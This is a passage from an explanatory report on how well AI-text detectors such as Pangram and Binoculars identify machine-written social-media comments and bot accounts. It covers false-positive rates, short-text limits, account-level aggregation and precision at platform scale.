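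Counting "mixed" text as AI can also overstate how common AI text is. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) counted it that way when they ran Pangram 3 on the websites, posts and emails of American candidates. Pangram flagged 3.7% of the emails. If it wrongly flags campaign emails as often as it flagged the old admissions essays, between 38% and 76% of those flags would be errors. The error rate for campaign emails may be different, but the true share of AI emails could be well below 3.7%.

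### Are detectors biased against non-native writers?

The best-known criticism of detectors also dates from 2023. Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test, and on average the detectors flagged more than half of the essays as AI-written. People still cite the study. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), an article by the founder of an education company, opens with it.

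This probably happened because these detectors scored how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words and familiar phrases. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, replied that its error rates differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Universities may find this reassuring, but nearly all comments are shorter than that.

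The pattern doesn't hold in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that Czech essays by non-native speakers were on average less predictable than those by native speakers. A detector that relied on predictability alone would therefore be more likely to flag the native speakers' essays.

Newer detectors have done better with non-native English. Requarth describes a 2026 paper in which researchers in Brussels ran Pangram on forty master's theses from their own faculty, all submitted before 2019 by non-native writers. Pangram flagged none. This shows that it doesn't have the gross bias of the 2023 detectors, which would have flagged twenty or more. But by the rule of thumb above, its true error rate could still be as high as about 7%. If Pangram wrongly flagged one such thesis in every hundred, a test of forty would still produce no flags two times in three. Theses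 are also long and carefully revised, so they are a poor stand-in for quick replies in a second language.

In the larger admissions study, Isley and colleagues found no evidence that detectors made more mistakes on essays by international applicants or by applicants who had to take an English test. These applicants were applying to a competitive American programme, so their English was probably better than that of many people who comment online. The evidence now leans against a large bias in the leading detectors on texts of a few hundred words, but these studies don't show whether the detectors are biased against people with weak English who write short comments.

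Detectors may wrongly flag other groups too. There are anecdotes about autistic writers, but little measurement so far. Liam Dugan, who wrote a doctoral thesis on AI detection, told Requarth that most people might never get a false positive, while others get them repeatedly because they "just happen to write like AI". If he is right, a platform using a detector with a low average false positive rate could still flag a small number of people again and again.

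### The vendors' claims

Pangram's *AI Detector* page advertises "99.9%+ Accuracy", and Indicator reports a company claim of 99.98%. Spero's figure of one false positive in 10,000 is more useful, because accuracy combines false positives and false negatives and depends on the share of texts that are machine-written. For example, if 1% of comments are machine-written, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

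The web-page test found two errors in 20,100, which almost exactly matches Spero's figure of one in 10,000. With so few errors, though, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 2,800. On admissions essays, Pangram's error rate reached about one in 1,000 in some years, ten times the advertised rate, even without counting "mixed" labels as errors. The company's figure is therefore realistic for some kinds of text but not all.

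The 99.98% claim holds up less well on text that a detector should catch. The web team also ran Pangram 4 on RAID, a public benchmark with text from many models, most from around 2023, and their figures imply that it missed about 13% of the AI text. It missed 29% in a benchmark of other languages. Results are better for English text from recent models. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero each caught all 200 texts written by three newer models and flagged none of 200 human texts from before 2022. Those samples are too small to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 0.01%.

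Some of the research on detectors also has ties to the companies that make them. GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access, although their results slightly favour Pangram when only the "AI" label is counted. Jabarian and Imas declare no conflicts of interest and recommend regular public audits of detectors, like regulators' stress tests of banks. According to Requarth, neither Pangram nor Substack, which has built Pangram's detector into its site, appears to have a plan for measuring errors in everyday use.

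Users have found that the same text can get different results. A research paper using Pangram identified three Wall Street Journal opinion pieces as AI-generated. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth quotes the newspaper's James Taranto, who ran the three articles through Pangram's website. It labelled one fully human, one 44% AI and one fully AI. The researchers' database had yet another combination of labels. A version change between the two scans might explain the differences, but an accused writer would have no way of knowing.

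The essayist Freddie deBoer reports a similar experience in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026). A reader accused him of using AI after Pangram labelled about 300 words of one of his essays as fully AI-written, with high confidence. He says he never uses AI to write. Pangram labelled the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that passage, as fully human, also with high confidence. When he cut the 300 words into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled those as human too.

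## How much accuracy is lost on short comments?

Pangram changed its label for a 300-word passage when Freddie deBoer cut it into pieces. Most comments have no more than 300 characters, or about 50 words. Text that short gives a detector much less evidence, and a threshold that suits essays can fail badly.

### Why short texts give noisier scores

Scorers such as Binoculars average a per-word value over the whole text, so one odd word matters more in a short text. Swapping "sharing" for "ruining" in the invented five-word thank-you reply lowers its average log-likelihood by about 1.2, while the same swap in a 200-word text would lower it by 0.03. In general, the random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so a text a quarter as long has a score twice as noisy.

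Janga and Zhan worked out what this does to a fixed threshold. Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts of 200 tokens. If the scores follow a bell curve, the threshold sits 2.33 standard deviations above the average human score. At 50 tokens the standard deviation is twice as large, so the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and about 12% of human texts score higher than that. The general formula is:

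FPR(n) = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

Here n₀ is the length at which the developer set the threshold, n is the length of the new text, and z is the number of standard deviations, 2.33 for a 1% false-positive rate. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The same threshold would wrongly flag 5% of human texts at 100 tokens and 30% at 10.

The formula assumes that human texts have the same average score at every length, but log-likelihood scores are lower for short texts. A language model predicts the opening words of a text poorly because it has almost no context for them, and a ten-token text is all opening words. In Janga and Zhan's data, the average human score fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10. The detector treats lower scores as more human, so a threshold set to flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens flagged only 1% at 10. But the average machine score fell even further,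 from −3.00 to −5.35, so the detector would have caught fewer than 4% of machine passages at 10 tokens.

Binoculars divides the actual surprise by the expected surprise to account for the missing context. Its average score for human text stayed at about 0.90 at every length, but false positives rose on shorter passages, roughly as the formula predicts. A threshold set for 5% false positives at 200 tokens wrongly flagged 16.7% of human passages at 50 tokens and 29.4% at 10. A platform that applies a threshold set on long text to short comments could therefore wrongly flag many of its users or miss nearly every bot, depending on the detector.

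### How much text a detector needs

A platform can control false positives by setting a separate threshold for each length. The harder problem is that human and machine scores overlap more as texts get shorter, so a threshold that spares people also spares bots. Janga and Zhan give a formula for the shortest text on which a detector can reach a chosen true-positive rate:

n* = (1 ÷ ρ) × [(z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁) ÷ (μ₁ − μ₀)]²

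The required length grows as individual token scores get noisier and shrinks as the average scores of human and machine text move further apart. Those averages are μ₀ for human text and μ₁ for machine text, with standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁. The tolerated false-positive rate sets z₁, and the desired true-positive rate sets z₂. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, corrects for the overlap in evidence between neighboring tokens.

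In one of their simulations, the gap between human and machine scores was 0.25, both standard deviations were 1 and ρ was 0.54. To catch 80% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate, a detector would need [(2.33 + 0.84) ÷ 0.25]² ÷ 0.54, or about 298 tokens (more than 200 words). Because the formula squares the gap, halving it would quadruple the text needed.

Real scores can be much worse. Janga and Zhan estimate that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens, or roughly 800 words, to catch 80% of AI text at a 5% false-positive rate. They extrapolated this figure from passages of at most 200 tokens.

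### What openly available detectors catch

For their main test, Janga and Zhan took human passages from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, all written before today's chatbots existed. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, write passages on the same topics. They then cut every passage to its first 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens and set a separate threshold for each length, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%. The table shows the share of machine passages caught with these thresholds, next to the false positives that a single threshold would have caused.

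| Tokens | Binoculars, AI text caught | Log-likelihood, AI text caught | Binoculars, human text flagged with one threshold set at 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 5.1% | 24.0% |
| 30 | 15.7% | 9.7% | 21.9% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% | 6.8% |

With false positives capped at 5% of human passages, log-likelihood caught less than 5% of machine passages at ten tokens, which is worse than flagging at random. Binoculars did better, but it still missed almost four in five machine passages at 50 tokens, or nearly 40 words.

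Binoculars' jump between 100 and 200 tokens partly reflects a change in the texts. Few of the news articles had 200 tokens, so the longest group was almost entirely Wikipedia passages and reviews, and Binoculars does best on reviews. At 50 tokens it caught 41% of machine-written reviews, 14% of news passages and 11% of Wikipedia passages. Comments probably resemble reviews more than encyclopedia entries, which is mildly encouraging. But all three kinds of text shared one threshold, so human reviews may also have been wrongly flagged more often.

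These scores are free, openly available, and not trained on examples of AI text. The strongest commercial classifiers do better, though Janga and Zhan didn't test any.

### Returning "not enough text"

Janga and Zhan propose that a detector give no verdict when a text is too short for one to mean much. Their rule works separately for each length:

1. Collect human texts of that length and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed.
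2. Run the detector on machine texts of the same length and count how many exceed the threshold.
3. If that share is below a minimum chosen in advance, even after allowing for sampling error, return "not enough text" for every text of that length.

With a minimum of 80%, the rule allowed no verdicts from any of the three detectors tested, at any length. With a minimum of 50%, it allowed verdicts only from Binoculars at 200 tokens. Even with a minimum of 30%, it allowed none below 200 tokens, so a platform that followed the rule with these detectors would get no verdict on an ordinary comment.

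Setting the thresholds doesn't take much data. In simulations with a target false-positive rate of 1%, using 1,000 human texts usually gave an actual rate between 0.5% and 1.8%. With only 100 texts, the rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 3.7%. A large platform could use its millions of comments from before ChatGPT. It would need to sort them into narrow length bands and set a threshold for each, because a single threshold for everything from 10 to 100 tokens made Binoculars wrongly flag 10.6% of the shortest passages and 1.4% of the longest.

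### Old comments from Reddit and YouTube

Running existing detectors on old comments also shows how often they mistake human writing for AI text. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini et al., 2026) tested several academic detectors on political comments from 2019, when hardly anyone could generate fluent text, so nearly every flag in the table is a false positive. The YouTube comments came from videos by CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, and the Reddit comments from three communities. The audit included only comments of more than 50 tokens because early trials on tweets and other short texts had produced even more false positives.

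| Detector | r/Democrats | r/Republican | r/BlackPeopleTwitter | YouTube, news videos | YouTube, comments about LGBTQ+ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 62% | 40% | 73% | 66–69% | 69–70% |
| RAIDAR | 18% | 11% | 9% | 14–17% | 19–21% |
| Ghostbuster | 13% | 18% | 13% | 17–21% | 27–30% |
| Binoculars | 15% | 15% | 21% | – | 24–25% |

RADAR's developers trained it against a paraphrasing model that tried to fool it. RAIDAR has a language model rewrite the text and measures how much changes, since models tend to alter AI text less than human text. Dutta and colleagues tuned RAIDAR and Ghostbuster to a false-positive rate of 1% on the kinds of text their developers used. On comments, their rates were 9 to 30 times higher. Length can't explain all of the increase, because the comments also differed from the tuning texts in slang and subject.

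Dutta and colleagues conclude that the detectors are slightly biased against liberal discussion and may harm Black and LGBTQ+ communities, but the evidence is mixed. RADAR and RAIDAR flagged r/Democrats more often than r/Republican, Ghostbuster did the reverse, and Binoculars flagged both about equally often. RADAR and Binoculars made the most mistakes on r/BlackPeopleTwitter, where RAIDAR made the fewest. The evidence is stronger for LGBTQ+ topics, where RAIDAR and Ghostbuster both made more mistakes than on other YouTube comments. But those comments were about LGBTQ+ people and not necessarily by them.

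A detector can also look biased if one group writes shorter posts. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* controlled for this by cutting Reddit posts to exactly 300 words. Its detector still flagged 1.7% of posts by users who were probably autistic, compared with 1.2% of posts by Reddit users in general.

Binoculars flagged 15.1% of r/Democrats comments from 2024 and 15.2% of those from 2019, so false positives alone could explain the 2024 figure.

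Dutta and colleagues tried to improve RAIDAR by adding its most confident mistakes to the training data, much as Pangram's developers did. False positives fell from 14.8% to 9.3% on Fox News comments, but only from 16.9% to 15.3% on MSNBC comments. Pangram's developers reported a far larger drop, but they used longer documents and a much larger pool of human text.

### Posts of about 15 words

In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested detectors on posts that averaged only 13 to 17 words. They started with 3,000 real posts about nine disasters and used software to list the facts in each. A small open model, further trained to imitate disaster posts, then wrote a new post from each list. One person wrote, "In Mexico the number of victims of an earthquake has grown up to 319". The model's version was "At least 319 people were killed by Mexico's earthquake, officials say". The data also included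 a lightly proofread copy of each human post and a more emotional version of each AI post.

OSM-Det, a free detector trained on social-media text, flagged 39.0% of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human ones. Its AUC was 0.521, barely better than guessing. Zhou and Zhan then used posts from other disasters to set a stricter threshold, aiming for 5% false positives. At that threshold, OSM-Det caught 10.4% of the AI posts and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the human ones.

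They also tried Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and asking a chatbot who wrote the post, using models from several companies. These 14 combinations had AUCs from 0.40 to 0.52. Twelve were below 0.5, meaning that the detector tended to rate AI posts as more human than human posts. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because it doesn't change which posts score higher.

This test was unusually hard because the model had been trained on thousands of posts of the same kind. A bot running on an ordinary chatbot with a short prompt would probably keep more of the chatbot's usual style.

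### Training a detector on short posts

Classifiers trained on short posts detect AI text much better than scores that need no training. *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) collected about 58,000 human posts in 22 languages from five platforms, where the typical text had between 9 and 18 words. Seven language models paraphrased each post three times in a row. Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and similar scores reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.75 on these texts, while classifiers trained on the same collection reached 0.95 to 0.98.

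The texts from Discord, a chat service, were the shortest but also the easiest to classify, so length isn't the only factor. Classifiers also did worse on new platforms. Those trained only on Discord messages averaged an AUC of 0.98 on Discord but 0.82 on Twitter. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained classifiers on imitations of real users and also found that accuracy rose with message length.

A good score on short posts can come from quirks in the data. Zhou and Zhan retrained the last step of OSM-Det on data from other disasters, and its AUC rose from 0.521 to 0.817. They then looked for quirks it might have learned and found that their own cleaning had left a stray "RT", the old marker for a retweet, in 10.8% of the AI posts and none of the human ones. About a fifth of the emotional AI posts also contained an em dash, compared with about 1% of the human posts.

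A simple classifier using only seven such features, including word count, separated the original human posts from the plain AI posts with an AUC of 0.784, compared with 0.733 for the retrained detector. When Zhou and Zhan removed the telltale features and retrained the detector, its AUC on this comparison fell to 0.594. Macko and colleagues' results may not have the same flaw, but a high AUC alone can't rule it out.

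Separate thresholds for each text length also help trained classifiers. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained a classifier on Kazakh texts. With the default threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 26.9% of human texts cut to 50 words. Adding more short texts to the training data lowered that to 13.2%. Without those added texts, a threshold chosen for 50-word texts lowered it to 1.5%, and the classifier still caught 79.4% of machine-written excerpts of that length. This is far better than Binoculars' results on English, though the texts and models differ. But with both changes, the classifier caught only 46% of the output of one Kazakh-built model and 61% of another's, neither of which it had trained on.

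Trained detectors still make a large share of their mistakes on short texts. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the human texts that the detector wrongly labeled as AI averaged 221 words, while those it labeled correctly averaged 421. The most common length was 34 words among the false positives and 14 among the AI texts it missed. Some of this clustering at short lengths may only reflect how many short texts were in the data.

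### What the commercial detectors accept

Commercial vendors set minimum lengths for this reason. In *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?*, Masrour (2025) uses the word "delve" to explain Pangram's 50-word minimum. The word was nearly 15 times as common in AI writing as in human writing in the company's data, but a person might still write "opportunity to delve into this", so a detector needs the surrounding sentences to tell whether a model wrote it.

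Pangram has since changed its minimum length twice. Version 3.1 required 75 words (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 3.1*). A month later, Thai (2026, *Introducing Pangram 3.2*) announced a return to 50 words and a 17% reduction in the false-negative rate on short social posts, with no increase in false positives. Thai doesn't give the starting rate, but if the older version missed 30 of every 100 AI posts, the newer one would miss about 25.

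Originality.ai requires at least 100 words on its website but sets no minimum for its API. According to its help page, *Minimum Word Counts For Scans*, accuracy is lower below 100 words. A platform could therefore get a score for a five-word reply and would have to decide whether to ignore it. GPTZero's minimum in 2023 was 250 characters, about 40 words, according to *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*. OpenAI's withdrawn detector needed 1,000 characters.

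The few independent tests below 75 words have conflicting results. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's error rates stayed near zero on passages under 50 words. The Decoder reported that GPTZero and Originality.ai did poorly on very short samples. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business puts GPTZero's AUC on short passages at 0.96. If the scores for human and AI text followed two equally wide bell curves, GPTZero would catch only about 56% of AI text at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 27% at 0.1%.

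*Is Pangram useful?* (2026), an anonymous test, found more mistakes. Its human texts were English translations of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval philosopher, and popular tweets by an X user called Roon. Pangram wrongly flagged 13 of 271 Aquinas passages (4.8%) averaging 36 words and 2 of 109 tweets averaging 34 words. Those texts are below Pangram's stated minimum length. But it also flagged 7 of 235 Aquinas passages of at least 50 words, when we would expect none at the company's rate of one in 10,000. It flagged 1 of 150 passages averaging 94 words.

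The tester chose Aquinas because his rigid, repetitive reasoning resembles AI text, so ordinary comments should be wrongly flagged less often. Pangram also marked 10 of its 13 mistakes on the shortest passages as low-confidence. A platform that ignored low-confidence flags would have wrongly flagged 3 of 271, or 1.1%. But the reviews that Jabarian and Imas used may have favored Pangram. Neither test used everyday replies, and their true error rate could be anywhere between the two results.

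Pangram tells moderation teams that comments are often too short for traditional detectors, and it offers to scan several pieces of content together to get a stronger signal.

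## Can a platform judge the account instead of the comment?

An eight-word reply gives a detector almost no evidence, but an active account may post hundreds of replies. Account-level detection combines evidence from many of an account's posts before judging the account. Pangram uses the same idea when it offers to scan several comments together.

The simplest method is to join an account's comments into one long text, but detectors are designed for text written in one go. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, studied 1,140 bots on Twitter (now X) that apparently ran on ChatGPT. They joined each bot's English tweets into one text and ran it through OpenAI's since-withdrawn detector. Most of the joined texts scored close to zero, which classified them as human writing. Scoring each tweet separately and averaging the scores worked better, with the bots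 averaging 57.7 out of 100 and a comparison group of human accounts averaging 48.6.

### Why many weak scores make a strong one

Suppose a detector's scores for human comments and for bot comments follow two equally wide bell curves, and the average bot score is d standard deviations higher. Averaging the scores of n comments from one account leaves that distance unchanged. If the scores are independent, though, it divides their random variation by √n. Measured in standard deviations of the averaged score, the gap becomes:

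gap after n comments = d × √n

A proof in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023), a paper about software that reads breast scans, connects the gap to the AUC:

AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Trokhymovych and colleagues' classifiers had an AUC of about 0.72 on single tweets from Yang and Menczer's bots. That corresponds to a gap (d) of 0.82 standard deviations between the bell curves for bot and human scores, so the curves overlap heavily. With 20 independent tweets, the gap would grow to 0.82 × √20, or about 3.7, and the AUC would reach 0.995.

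In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reach a similar result without assuming bell curves, using a Twitter account as their example. They prove that detection becomes possible with enough samples as long as machine text differs at all from human text. As with text length in Janga and Zhan's formula, the number of samples needed quadruples if newer models halve the difference. The proof concerns the best possible detector, which nobody has, and it assumes that the samples are either all human-written or all machine-written.

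### Why 20 comments count as about 10

With 20 randomly chosen tweets per account, the best classifier that Trokhymovych and colleagues tested reached an AUC of about 0.97, not 0.995, probably because the tweets were not independent. People have writing habits, so if one of a person's comments sounds like a chatbot, the next one probably will too.

Statisticians correct for this with the intra-class correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between accounts. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the correction to several texts by the same person. It amounts to replacing n with a smaller effective number:

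effective number = n ÷ (1 + ρ × (n − 1))

Even a small ρ can greatly reduce the effective number of items. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 items per group and a ρ of 0.1, the effective number is only 29% of the actual one. The AUC of 0.97 implies that the 20 tweets counted as about 10 independent ones, which puts ρ at about 0.05. Scores that don't follow bell curves could also explain part of the shortfall.

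The formula also caps the effective number of comments at 1 ÷ ρ, which is 20 here, however many an account posts. The table shows the effect on a detector with a single-comment AUC of 0.72. The last column gives the share of bot accounts caught if the platform accepts wrongly flagging 1% of human accounts.

| Comments per account | AUC if independent | AUC with ρ = 0.05 | Bots caught with ρ = 0.05 |
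|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 44% |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 62% |
| 50 | above 0.999 | 0.99 | 79% |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.99 | 85% |

Going from one comment to 20 makes a nearly useless detector a fairly good one. Going from 50 to 100 adds little.

The last column may be too optimistic, because it assumes that human and bot accounts vary equally. In Yang and Menczer's data, the average scores of human accounts had a standard deviation of 9.7, compared with 2.6 for bots. The threshold that gave the best balance of precision and bots caught was 52.7. If the averages follow bell curves, that threshold catches about 97% of the bots but also flags a third of the people. To flag only 1% of people, the threshold would have to be about 71, which would miss nearly all the bots, even though the same figures imply a respectable AUC of about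 0.82.

OpenAI's 2023 detector performed poorly, and better classifiers may separate the groups more cleanly. But averaging scores across an account's comments removes only the random errors in scoring single comments. If some people "just happen to write like AI", as Liam Dugan suggests, a longer record will raise the detector's confidence score for the wrong label.

### A detector trained on imitations of real people

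Trokhymovych and colleagues published the most thorough test of account-level text detection in June 2026. They trained classifiers on AI imitations they had made of Reddit and Telegram users. The imitations covered 6,326 people in 36 communities and 17 languages. Each prompt described the user, including topics they liked and disliked, based on up to ten of their older conversations. For half of the imitations, the prompt also contained the five older conversations most similar to the current one, to show the model how the person usually responded.

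The researchers also replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks in the AI replies, unless the user habitually typed them. This makes the test harder, since those characters would otherwise identify many AI replies. But real messages still contained links about seven times as often as the imitations, so a classifier could have learned to treat a link as a sign of a human.

They trained three classifiers, each starting from a small multilingual language model. The best one on single messages, built on XLM-RoBERTa, had the overall AUC of 0.969 mentioned earlier. The table shows how its accuracy varied.

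| Test messages | AUC |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 characters | 0.920 |
| 50–150 characters | 0.976 |
| Over 150 characters | 0.990 |
| Written by Gemma (8 billion parameters) | 0.978 |
| Written by Qwen (235 billion parameters) | 0.961 |
| Written without the user's similar conversations | 0.986 |
| Written with them | 0.953 |

An AUC of 0.92 on messages of about eight words is far better than the free scorers achieve on short text. But the same two models generated both the training and test messages. Replies were somewhat harder to detect when they came from the larger model or drew on the user's own past conversations, and a bot operator could do both. The AUC was only 0.733 in Chinese but above 0.93 in every other language.

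Trokhymovych and colleagues tested the detectors on Yang and Menczer's bots' tweets, which none of the detectors had seen in training. They averaged each account's scores and measured how well the averages separated bots from people.

| Detector | AUC, single tweet | AUC, whole account |
|---|---|---|
| Their classifier, mBERT version | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| Their classifier, XLM-RoBERTa version | 0.714 | 0.972 |
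| Their classifier, Gemma 3 version | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| OSM-Det | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| Classifier trained on MultiSocial data | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| Binoculars | 0.550 | 0.688 |

Averaging helped every detector. The three versions of their own classifier were almost equally good on single tweets, but their AUCs on whole accounts ranged from 0.941 to 0.989. The Gemma 3 version's errors presumably cluster more on particular accounts, which would give it a higher ρ. A platform that chose a detector by its accuracy on single comments could therefore pick the wrong one for judging accounts.

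Errors also seem to cluster by user in the researchers' own data, where averaging over each user's messages raised the XLM-RoBERTa version's AUC only from 0.969 to 0.993. If the errors had been independent, four messages per user would have been enough to raise it above 0.999. Language is one possible cause, because a classifier that handles Chinese badly will repeatedly misjudge the same Chinese speaker.

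A platform would probably score below 0.989 today. Trokhymovych and colleagues note that the bots date from 2023, before language models wrote as well as they do now. The bots were also relatively easy to spot because they had revealed that they were bots.

The comparison group is another problem, because Yang and Menczer took their 1,140 human accounts from older datasets, with tweets collected years before ChatGPT, while most of the bots promoted cryptocurrency in 2023. Averaging magnifies any consistent difference between two groups, including differences in topic or period unrelated to who wrote the tweets. This may explain part of the jump for OSM-Det, which did barely better than chance on the disaster posts in *CrisisFake*.

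Trokhymovych and colleagues say platforms should not use their models for automatic bans and that a person should review any decision to punish an account, because the models can mistake real people for bots. Janga and Zhan likewise recommend against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

### When to stop counting

An account's comments arrive one at a time, not in batches of 20, so the platform has to decide when it has seen enough. If it flags an account as soon as the detector flags any one comment, false flags accumulate, as they did over the applicants' five essays. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) shows that the chance of at least one false flag approaches 100% as a person keeps posting. At a false-positive rate of 1% per comment, it reaches 63% after 100 comments. Even at Spero's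 rate of one in 10,000, about one in ten people with 1,000 comments would get a false flag.

Chen and Wang propose a rule that treats the decision as a series of bets. The software starts with a stake of 1. For each new text from the account, it compares the detector's score with that of a known human text, and bets part of the stake that the account's scores differ from human ones. If the account is human, wins and losses balance on average. If a language model is writing, the scores keep differing in the same direction and the stake grows. The software flags the account once the stake reaches, say, 100.

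This method is appealing because of Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair bets. Someone who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, however long they play. So the platform can check an account after every comment and still keep the false-positive rate below a fixed limit.

Judging an account takes longer than judging a comment because the method needs many texts. Chen and Wang tested it on news about the 2024 Olympics and on AI-written versions of the same stories. With ideal settings, the best detectors needed about 100 texts to identify the AI source. When the software had to estimate the settings from the first ten texts, most detectors needed around 300, and some exceeded the guaranteed false-positive rate. The guarantee also assumes that a person's average score stays within a chosen distance of the reference texts. Someone with a very unusual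 style may fall outside that distance, and increasing it makes bots slower to catch.

### Evidence that only the platform has

A platform knows more about an account than the text of its comments. Its servers record when each comment arrived, how soon after the post it came, whether it was sent from a phone, a browser or a script, and from which network address. A person might reply to one post within ten seconds, but not to 300 posts in a day that quickly. Forty accounts that share a device and post at the same times are suspicious even if every comment reads well.

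Researchers can see some of this from outside, and it can be revealing. Taken one at a time, Yang and Menczer's bots looked human. Botometer, a tool that examines over 1,000 features of a Twitter account, missed nearly all of them. The bots were conspicuous as a group:

- Each one followed about 13 of the others, with little variation, whereas follower counts on real accounts vary widely.
- They replied to one another about 12 times as often as accounts in a comparison group did.
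- They linked to the same three websites, which shared an internet address and had been registered within two days of each other.

*TRACE-Bot*, the detection system that treats AI-like wording as a sign of a bot, uses several kinds of public data. It writes an account's history as a string of letters, one for each original post, retweet or reply, and then runs a file-compression program on it. Repetitive activity compresses to a smaller size than a person's irregular activity. The system also runs two text detectors on every tweet and records the average, spread and extremes of each account's scores, along with the share that are high. A neural network then combines these figures with profile details such as the account's age and follower count.

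In a test on Yang and Menczer's bots, *TRACE-Bot* classified 98.5% of 456 accounts correctly. Removing the text scores lowered this to 98.0%, a difference of two accounts. The system did as well using only profile data, but its accuracy fell to 82% using only text scores. On a second dataset, of simulated bots, it was slightly more accurate without the text scores.

Text may still be useful. The two text detectors were older, general-purpose scorers, and Trokhymovych and colleagues' classifier would probably have added more. Profile data also had an unfair advantage, since the human accounts came from older collections and differences in age or activity could reveal which group an account belonged to. *TRACE-Bot* used only public data, so it can't show how much data on devices and network addresses would add, which only the platforms can measure.

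### How a text score could join the other signals

A platform can combine signals about an account by multiplying odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of accounts are bots, so the odds that a random account is a bot are 1 to 99. If an account has a high average text score, and scores that high are 20 times as common among bots as among people, the odds rise to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. If the account also posts around the clock, which is 30 times as common among bots, the odds rise to 600 to 99, a probability of about 86%.

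The sales manager who has ChatGPT write every comment gets an equally high text score, but posts from one phone, during office hours, a few times a week. If that pattern is five times as common among people as among bots, the odds that the account is a bot fall from 20:99 to 4:99, or a probability of about 4%. Averaging text scores alone would only have strengthened the evidence that a model wrote the comments.

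Multiplying is valid only if the signals are independent within each group. High posting volume and round-the-clock posting usually occur together, so counting both in full would exaggerate the evidence. In practice, a platform would train a model on accounts it has already investigated to learn how much weight to give each signal. Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest combining their text scores with posting rhythm and network data this way, though they haven't tested it. They have released their mBERT classifier, which has only 180 million parameters, so a platform could run it on its own machines without paying a vendor for each scan.

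### What it misses

New accounts have little history to average. Yang and Menczer tried their method on a random sample of Twitter accounts. Of the 3,870 they could retrieve, only 1,986 had at least one English tweet of their own among their latest 100. Their threshold labelled 815 of these as bots. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted only one or two very short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60, above the average for the actual bots.

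If a platform waits for a minimum number of comments before judging an account by its text, every bot can post that many first. With a minimum of 20, a bot that comments all day would reach it within hours, while one that posts twice a day would have ten days. An operator with many accounts could replace each one before it reached the minimum. For those accounts, the platform has to rely on signals available from the first comment, such as the device, the network address and connections to accounts it has already removed.

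Accounts that mix human and machine writing are also hard to catch. If a bot writes half of an account's comments, the gap between the account's average score and a human's is half as large as it would be for a fully automated account. If comments were uncorrelated, the platform would need four times as many comments to reach the same accuracy. With a ρ of 0.05, no number of comments would be enough, because the AUC would level off at about 0.90.

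## How many real people would be wrongly suppressed?

Large platforms receive so many comments that even a small false-positive rate affects thousands of people a day. Suppose a platform gets 10 million comments a day and runs a detector that catches 80% of AI text. The table shows how many human comments it would wrongly flag at two base rates of AI comments and two false-positive rates.

| Share of comments AI-written | False-positive rate | AI comments caught | Human comments wrongly flagged | Precision |
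|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 80,000 | 99,000 | 45% |
| 10% | 1% | 800,000 | 90,000 | 90% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 80,000 | 990 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 800,000 | 900 | 99.9% |

The last column comes from this formula:

precision = (base rate × true-positive rate) ÷ (base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

When AI text is rare, cutting false positives improves precision far more than catching more AI text does. In the first row, a detector that caught every AI comment would still have a precision of only 50%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 89%.

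### One detector on different platforms

Pangram's data suggest that AI wrote about a quarter of longer LinkedIn comments and 2% of longer Reddit replies. If the detector in the table had a false-positive rate of 1%, people would have written about 4% of the comments it flagged on LinkedIn, which LinkedIn might find acceptable. On Reddit, people would have written about 38% of the flagged replies.

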